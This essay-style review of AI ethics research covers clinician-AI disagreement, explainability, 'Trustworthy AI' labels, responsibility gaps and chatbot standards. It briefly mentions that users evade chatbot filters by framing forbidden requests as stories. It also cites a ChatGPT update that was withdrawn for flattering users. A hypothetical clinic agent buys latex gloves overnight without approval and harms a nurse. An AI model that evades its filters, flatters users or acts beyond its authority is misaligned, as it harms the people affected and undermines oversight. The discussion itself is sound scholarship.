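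A match is therefore weak confirmation if the software was given the physician's diagnosis. For stronger confirmation, the hospital would have to give the software the patient's data without the physician's conclusion, which is hard if that conclusion is already in the notes. This also counts against a system that only reacts to the physician's diagnosis, if it has to read that diagnosis first. *Auditing medical multi-agent AI reveals risks of false consensus* (2025) gives similar advice about teams of AI agents. Repeated agreement is not a second opinion, and a later agent adds assurance only if it goes back to the source material and contributes something new.

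In January 2026, Gommers and colleagues published in *The Lancet* the full results of a Swedish randomised trial that compared breast screening with and without AI in about 106,000 women. In the AI group, software gave each mammogram a risk score. One radiologist then read most of the images, and two read those with the highest scores. In the comparison group, two radiologists read every image without AI. Screening with AI detected 80.5% of cancers, against 73.8% without it, and caused no more false alarms. Cancers that appeared between screenings were 12% less common with AI, but this difference was not statistically significant.

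These results weaken the practical side of Jongsma and Sand's objection, because they show that a screening programme can find more cancers with only one human reader for most images. They do not test the rule that a disagreement between physician and software should bring in a second physician. In Sweden the software assessed the images first, and a high risk score brought in a second radiologist whether or not the first had disagreed with the software. The trial therefore does not show how well a second physician resolves such conflicts, and it cannot settle who should be held responsible for a missed tumour.

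### How much explanation is enough?

Kempt and Nagel's argument depends on the lack of an explanation for the software's output, but physicians do not always explain their decisions fully either. In *Relative explainability and double standards in medical decision-making*, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel (2022) reject "absolute explainability", the view that AI must be explainable whatever the alternatives. They argue that the standard for AI should be "relative" and depend on how well people can explain similar decisions.

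They first ask what purposes explanations serve. Experts ought to understand their tools, and explanations help them find errors and improve performance. Patients need some explanation to give informed consent, and the public needs one to check a system for bias. But physicians often meet these needs only in part. In an emergency, a doctor may check only a few telling signs, and can explain why this shortcut is reliable without giving a complete causal account of the illness. Demanding a complete account only from AI would be a double standard.

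Nagel and her co-authors nevertheless think that a higher standard for AI is justified. A physician chooses a shortcut and can abandon it, so the physician can take responsibility for using it. AI often supplies the data behind the diagnosis, which leaves the physician no practical way to opt out. They propose to meet the higher standard mainly before the software reaches the clinic. A certifying body would test the software's accuracy and reliability, much as regulators approve a drug based on its effects and side effects. In the clinic, physicians and patients would need only output that they can interpret, comparable to the leaflet in a box of pills.

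Kempt and Nagel had resisted the comparison with drugs as a way of settling disagreements. The positions are consistent if certification justifies using the software at all, and the rule then covers individual conflicts. But they would not certify an AI that cannot be said to outperform people, which makes it harder to explain why a person should settle the conflict. Their best answer is that a second physician may have information about the patient that the software lacks.

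In *Justice and the normative standards of explainability in healthcare*, Kempt, Freyer and Nagel (2022) question the tendency to accept lower standards of explainability in particular settings and defend an ambitious but practicable standard. Their argument somewhat weakens the case for the exemption for places without doctors, where patients would get a diagnosis that nobody there could assess. The wider debate remains open. In *The ethical requirement of explainability for AI-DSS in healthcare*, Freyer, Groß and Lipprandt (2024) reviewed the reasons for and against requiring explanations from diagnostic AI and found that the two sides were actively responding to each other.

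### When there is no time to ask

Four years later, Jongsma and Sand returned to the rule with Pozzi in *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine* (2026), which presents a hypothetical case about treatment. A 75-year-old arrives at an emergency department with sudden shortness of breath, and a scan shows a small pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lung. Blood thinners are risky because the patient also has chronic kidney disease and a history of bleeding in the gut. A well-tested AI system recommends a full dose, but the physician, Dr Parker, prefers close monitoring without drugs.

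Pozzi and colleagues argue that waiting for a second physician could delay treatment and harm the patient. The second physician might also recommend a third option, such as drugs that dissolve the clot, which would add another disagreement. Even if the two physicians agree, they will still disagree with the software.

The original rule covers only diagnoses, and here Parker and the software agree on the diagnosis. Pozzi and colleagues recognise this, but reasonably extend the rule to treatment, where the same worries about responsibility arise. Kempt and Nagel could extend their exemption too. If the need for care outweighs the rule when no doctor is available, it should also outweigh the rule when no second doctor is available in time. The example is also less urgent than the objection requires. The patient is stable and Parker plans to wait and watch, which probably leaves time to phone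 a second doctor.

The possibility of a third recommendation is harder to answer. Kempt and Nagel can say that two physicians are able to discuss their differences, but discussion does not guarantee agreement. If the physicians still disagreed, Kempt and Nagel would have to let the physician in charge decide after hearing the colleague.

Pozzi and colleagues also object to treating disagreement as a contest that one side must win. Parker might respond to the software with a compromise between the two plans, such as a short course of blood thinners. She also knows things the software may not, such as the patient's fear of bleeding after earlier bad experiences with the drugs. The two groups disagree less on this point than the criticism suggests. In the companion paper, Kempt, Heilinger and Nagel quote the American philosopher John Dewey, who called conflict "the gadfly of thought", and treat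 the right kind of conflict as a chance to improve a diagnosis.

They still differ over whether hospitals should have a standard procedure. Pozzi and colleagues think disagreements have too many sources for any single protocol to suit them all. They are right that no protocol will give the best response in every case, but a junior doctor alone on a night shift needs a default. A hospital could adopt the rule for diagnoses that can wait, and in an emergency let the physician act at once and have a colleague review the decision afterwards.

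## Can AI be trustworthy or responsible, and who answers for what it does?

Kempt and Nagel base their rule for hospitals on the assumption that diagnostic software cannot bear responsibility for its advice. Nagel and Niël Conradie assume the same about AI in general. They therefore object when governments call their policies "Trustworthy AI" or "Responsible AI", because these names sound like descriptions of machines.

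### The argument against "Trustworthy AI"

Conradie and Nagel (2024), in *No Agent in the Machine*, call words such as "trustworthy" and "responsible" agentially loaded notions, because they properly apply only to agents. The European Union and the United States have used "Trustworthy AI" in their policies, and China and India have adopted "Responsible AI". The argument runs as follows:

1. Many AI policies have labels that join an agentially loaded notion to the word "AI".
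2. Such labels encourage laypeople, if only implicitly, to apply the notion to the technology itself.
3. These notions fit only agents.
4. Current AI technologies are not agents.
5. The labels therefore give people an incentive to credit AI with a trustworthiness or responsibility that it does not have.

Conradie and Nagel conclude that policymakers should avoid the labels "trustworthy AI" and "responsible AI" in any general AI policy. They suggest speaking instead of being trustworthy and responsible *about* AI, so that the adjectives describe the people around the product rather than the product itself. Suppose a city buys software that ranks applicants for public housing. Officials who ask whether the software is trustworthy might check only whether it has passed its tests. To be trustworthy about the software, they would also have to ask whether the housing office has told applicants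 about it and who there will hear their complaints.

Other philosophers had already argued that only agents can be trustworthy. Ryan's *In AI We Trust* (2020) describes a "normative" account of trust, on which the trusted party must understand what others expect, be appropriate to blame for letting them down, and be free to break the trust for a good reason. Ryan's example is a friend who agrees to keep a secret and then learns that it concerns a politician locked in a basement. The friend should call the police, and has to work that out alone. *Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (2024) objects that Ryan applies standards from human relationships to machines without showing that they are appropriate.

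One experiment partly supports the claim about laypeople. *The impact of labeling automotive AI as trustworthy or reliable* (2025) compared how people judged AI in cars when it was labeled "trustworthy" and when it was labeled "reliable". The "trustworthy" label led participants to rate the technology as easier to use and to attribute more benevolence to it, a quality that people normally look for in one another. Conradie and Nagel fear this kind of effect. But the label did not make participants significantly more likely to trust the AI to act in their best interest, and it made no significant difference in scenarios about accountability and blame.

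A chatbot's design probably does more than the name of any policy to make people treat software as an agent. According to Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability*, human-like features can make a system feel more trustworthy and lead users to share too much or rely on it too heavily. A defender of labels such as "trustworthy AI" might reply that shoppers who buy fair-trade coffee do not think the beans are fair, but the comparison is limited because chatbots, unlike coffee, hold conversations with their users.

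### Trust and distrust in machines

In *Making Trust Safe for AI?* (2023), Viehoff, a philosopher at Utrecht University, questions whether trust should be reserved for agents. Most prominent accounts start from trust between people and define it as relying on someone for some further reason, such as their goodwill. Viehoff argues that several well-known arguments against applying the word to machines are inconclusive, and that the debate has overlooked distrust. If only agents can be trusted, it seems only agents can be distrusted, and people lose a way of criticising machines.

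A rejected housing applicant might say that she distrusts the ranking software. On the narrow account, she should say that she distrusts the housing office or that the software is unreliable. But she may have no objection to the officials, and the software may do exactly what its designers intended. Her complaint may be that its purpose does not serve people like her. Conradie and Nagel could direct that complaint at whoever chose the purpose, but this helps her only if she can find out who that was. Viehoff's account seems to describe ordinary speech better. It also casts doubt on the premise that notions such as trust apply only to agents, because if she can properly distrust the software, her neighbour can properly trust it. The case against official labels would then have to rest on their effects.

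Defenders of "Trustworthy AI" need to explain how it differs from reliable AI. Zanotti, Petrolo and colleagues (2023) describe why this is difficult in *Keep trusting! A plea for the notion of Trustworthy AI*. If trust is only a belief about performance, it is hard to distinguish trustworthy AI from reliable AI, but if trust requires goodwill, calling AI trustworthy is a category error.

In *Trustworthy AI*, Kelp and Simion (2024) defend an account on which AI can be trustworthy. As *Beyond the algorithm* (2026) explains it, they define trustworthiness as a disposition to fulfil one's obligations. Goodwill can add to it but is not required. An AI system's obligations come from its functions, which derive either from the designer's intentions or from a history of successful performance. A chatbot whose function is to inform people would be untrustworthy if it flattered them instead, however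 reliably it did so.

This captures a real difference, but "obligation" seems to presuppose agency too. A person who fails to meet an obligation can recognise the failure and owe an apology, whereas a faulty machine only needs repair. Conradie and Nagel could therefore reply that the problem they raised also applies to "obligation". Whichever side is right, changing the words used in policy will not settle how people talk. The interview study *Adaptable robots, ethics, and trust* concludes that people will keep reasoning intuitively about trusting AI, as they do about animals and young children.

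### Who answers for a crash?

If a machine cannot be responsible for what it does, either some person is or nobody is. The philosopher Andreas Matthias first stated this problem for machines that learn from experience. Danaher writes in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022) that Matthias thought people must either accept that such machines will do things for which no one is responsible, or give up the convenience of using them.

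The reasoning depends on the principle that people are to blame only for what they can control. *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions* illustrates this with a driver whose wheel comes off. She is blameless if she drives responsibly, has the car checked regularly and could not have foreseen the fault. A company whose driverless taxi brakes for a shadow and injures a cyclist is in a similar position if it has tested the car properly. Still, the cyclist's injury is not simply bad luck, because somebody chose to put the taxi on the road. *From liability gaps to liability overlaps* contrasts being hit by lightning with being hit by a drone, which somebody knowingly chose to fly.

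Conradie and Nagel's *Taking responsibility for the outcomes of autonomous technologies* (2025) approaches such cases through the idea of taking responsibility, which Nagel later recommended to the Ethics Council. Blame depends on what someone did or failed to do before the accident, but even an innocent person can take responsibility, either afterwards or by committing to it beforehand. The philosopher Bruce Waller draws this distinction in *Against Moral Responsibility*. As Danaher explains in a blog post, *Dennett - Taking Responsibility is Good* (2011), Waller holds that taking responsibility for an outcome does not make a person morally responsible for it.

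In the taxi case, an executive of the company could visit the cyclist, explain what the company knows about the braking, and pay for the treatment and lost wages. The company could also keep similar cars off the road until engineers have fixed the problem with shadows. None of this requires the executive to confess to a fault that nobody committed. The company is the obvious candidate to answer for the harm because it chose to run the taxis, earns money from them and can change how they operate. The passenger did not make those choices and cannot change how the taxis operate. The engineers who trained the vision system may owe the cyclist an explanation, even if the company pays.

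Whether this closes the responsibility gap depends on which kind of responsibility was missing. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* (2024) points out that philosophers in this debate mean different things by "responsibility". Some ask who deserves punishment, and others ask who must explain and justify what happened. Taking responsibility can close a gap in answerability, because the executive gives the cyclist someone who answers for what happened. But if nobody was at fault before the visit, the cyclist still has no one to blame, and the visit only makes that easier to live with.

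It also depends on someone being willing to answer. Tigard's *Technological Answerability and the Severance Problem* (2021) starts with the injured person and treats the demand for answers as a way of finding out who is responsible. A cyclist who keeps asking may find out more than one who waits for the company to come forward. But the person who answers may not be the one responsible. The researcher Madeleine Elish coined the term "moral crumple zone" for people who absorb the blame when an automated system fails, much as the front of a car absorbs an impact. An employee who watches thirty taxis on a screen could easily end up in this position. According to an article on AIhub, such people also prevent most failures through constant small corrections, for which the AI gets the credit. Nagel's proposed record of who made each decision would help here, because it would also identify the manager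 who decided that one person could watch thirty cars.

Being willing to answer for a crash afterwards may do little to prevent it. *Mele's Digital Zygote* (2025) makes a related point about Tigard's suggestion that people can respond to faulty technology with forward-looking measures. Debugging a neural network is a fitting response to a malfunction, but it does not stop developers from releasing unsafe products. A company could take responsibility after every crash and still test too little, so legal penalties for poor testing would still be necessary.

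Several philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), argue that autonomous AI does not cause one. *Agency and Architectural Limits* (2026) calls the gap a mirage, arguing that AI systems built to optimise a goal cannot respond to norms and so cannot take on any responsibility, which stays entirely with the people who design, deploy and operate them. This agrees with Conradie and Nagel that the machine is not an agent, but draws a stricter conclusion, that AI concentrates human responsibility. The weakness is that this leaves open how to divide that responsibility among the people involved, which the cyclist still needs to know. If they all did their jobs properly, they may have duties to the cyclist without being to blame.

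### What should a chatbot say?

A chatbot can fail people without causing an injury anyone would investigate. In *Appropriateness is all you need!* (2023), Kempt, Lavie and Nagel ask what standard a chatbot's replies should meet. Kempt wrote the paper, and Nagel and Alon Lavie, a language technologist at Carnegie Mellon University, commented on and contributed to all parts.

The paper examines how Google trained LaMDA, an earlier chatbot. Paid raters judged whether its replies made sense, were specific and interesting, and agreed with outside sources. A chatbot could score well on all of these measures and still use slurs. The only ethical measure was "safety", a list of things to avoid, such as risks of harm, unjust effects on disadvantaged groups and harmful misinformation. Kempt and colleagues use the term "safety-normativity" for the view that a safe system doesn't need to meet any further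 ethical standard.

They argue that this view fails even in practice. Users can get around a chatbot's filters by asking for forbidden content as part of a story. Stricter filters make the chatbot bland, which they call "milquetoasting", after a timid comic-strip character. ChatGPT gave no answer when asked what religion the first Jewish president of the United States would have, although the question contains the answer.

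Safety also gives no basis for choosing between two harmless replies. If a user mentions that their grandmother recently died, a chatbot that ends the conversation says nothing dangerous, but people would call a human who did this insensitive. Kempt and colleagues therefore propose three kinds of appropriateness. Technical-discursive appropriateness covers the rules that make conversation possible, such as consistency and giving reasons. Social appropriateness varies with culture. In the United States, "How are you?" is often part of a greeting, whereas Germans who ask usually want to know. Moral appropriateness covers what speakers owe one another in any culture, and may require a chatbot to object to a racist remark when silence would be "safe".

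Appropriateness depends on context, however, and users can invent a context. A murder mystery may need gruesome details, but someone could also use a fictional frame to produce Holocaust denial. Kempt and colleagues admit that their standard could fail here for the same reason as safety. They add three conditions:

- **Positionality:** a chatbot needs a default role in conversation, as a chatbot rather than an imitation human, and there should be roles it will not take on.
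- **Acceptability:** the remaining risks must be ones that users can reasonably accept, and the chatbot should turn down some requests because of what the user is asking for.
- **Value alignment:** people must first agree on what chatbots are for, which means examining the goals of the companies as well as the behaviour of the software.

To test this, they suggest "challenge sets", collections of difficult cases written by hand, which researchers already used for machine translation. In a useful case, a cold or rude reply would pass as safe but fail as inappropriate. This makes the standard measurable, but somebody still has to decide which replies pass. Kempt and colleagues worry that company raters teach chatbots the manners of corporate America, and they want companies to publish these norms for public debate. Whoever writes a challenge set would have the same influence as the raters,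 so the tests should be published for debate too.

Developers have since moved some way towards this broader standard. OpenAI published its first *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave, in May 2024, and Anthropic publishes a constitution for its model Claude. Both cover honesty and tone as well as dangerous content. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT too flattering, a fault that a list of dangerous topics would not cover. But the companies still write these documents themselves. Chatbots sold as companions have moved away from the paper's idea of positionality by taking on the role of a friend or partner. Brookings reports cases where long conversations with such chatbots appeared to intensify delusional thinking and emotional reliance.

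The 2023 paper is in tension with *No Agent in the Machine*. Kempt and colleagues write that speakers owe each other certain positive duties, and that people should expect a general-purpose chatbot to fulfil them too. But if a chatbot is not an agent, it can have no duties. The simplest way to reconcile the papers is to apply "appropriate" to the chatbot's reply and assign the duty to the company that offers the chatbot. On this reading, when a reply leaves a grieving user without support, the reply is inappropriate and the company has failed in its duty to the user.

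### AI agents that work unsupervised

Conradie and Nagel's premise, published in June 2024, concerns the AI technologies of that time. By late 2026 companies were running AI agents that work on a task for many hours and choose their own steps. Applying the premise to these systems goes beyond the paper. On some definitions of agency, the premise is now false. According to *AI and the Responsibility-Bearing Status of Authorship* (2026), the philosophers Floridi and Sanders hold that artificial systems may count as agents if they are interactive, autonomous and adaptable. The newest systems plausibly meet these conditions.

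Other definitions are stricter. *Is the ‘Agent’ Paradigm a Limiting Framework for Next-Generation Intelligent Systems?* (2025) distinguishes "agentic" software, which is modelled on agency, from "agential" systems, which are fully autonomous, produce themselves, and so far include only living things. Crook, in *Risks Deriving from the Agential Profiles of Modern AI Systems*, places modern AI between traditional tools and full agents.

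The argument against "Trustworthy AI" rests only on the claim that AI systems lack the kind of agency that makes someone answerable, so it does not depend on how this dispute is settled. Acting without supervision is not enough for that kind of agency. Suppose a clinic tells an AI agent to cut the cost of its supplies. Overnight, without anyone's approval, the agent cancels the usual order and buys latex gloves, and a nurse with a latex allergy develops a severe rash. When the manager asks for an explanation, the agent can report that the latex gloves were a third cheaper, but according to the argument it is not answerable for the harm.

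*Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) describes a person as answerable for an action when they can cite their reasons for it, even if they do not appreciate the moral weight of those reasons. The purchasing agent might pass this modest test if the price really did produce its choice. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (2026) cites the computer scientist Virginia Dignum, who counts justifying decisions as part of accountability, and Michael Winikoff, who thinks trust in autonomous systems also requires a social framework for recourse. The agent cannot offer the nurse that recourse, because it has no money to compensate her and loses nothing by apologising. She has to seek it from the clinic or the company that supplied the agent.

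The same holds for what agents report. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a machine's "assertions" can justify a belief or an action only where people accept responsibility for them. If the agent had reported that the gloves were latex-free, the manager could rely on the report only if someone accepted responsibility for it.

Some philosophers would let AI itself bear responsibility. *How AI Systems Can Be Blameworthy* defends one version of this view. *Do GenAI avatars open new responsibility gaps?* reports another, from Christian List, who compares AI systems to organisations. A company has no feelings, yet people hold it responsible. The comparison is helpful, but a company can answer for what it does because it has assets a court can seize and officers who speak for it. An AI agent would need similar arrangements, and people would have to set them up and run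 them.

The hardest case for Conradie and Nagel is an agent that no person or firm answers for. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) notes that people usually hold a tool's operator responsible, but that an autonomous AI system may have no human operator, and it warns of a flood of economic activity for which no entity is responsible. If the purchasing agent's supplier had gone bankrupt and left the software running on rented computers, nobody might take responsibility for its orders. A regulator could require each agent to have a registered person or firm that has agreed to answer for it, and could require the companies that rent out the computers to shut down any agent without one.
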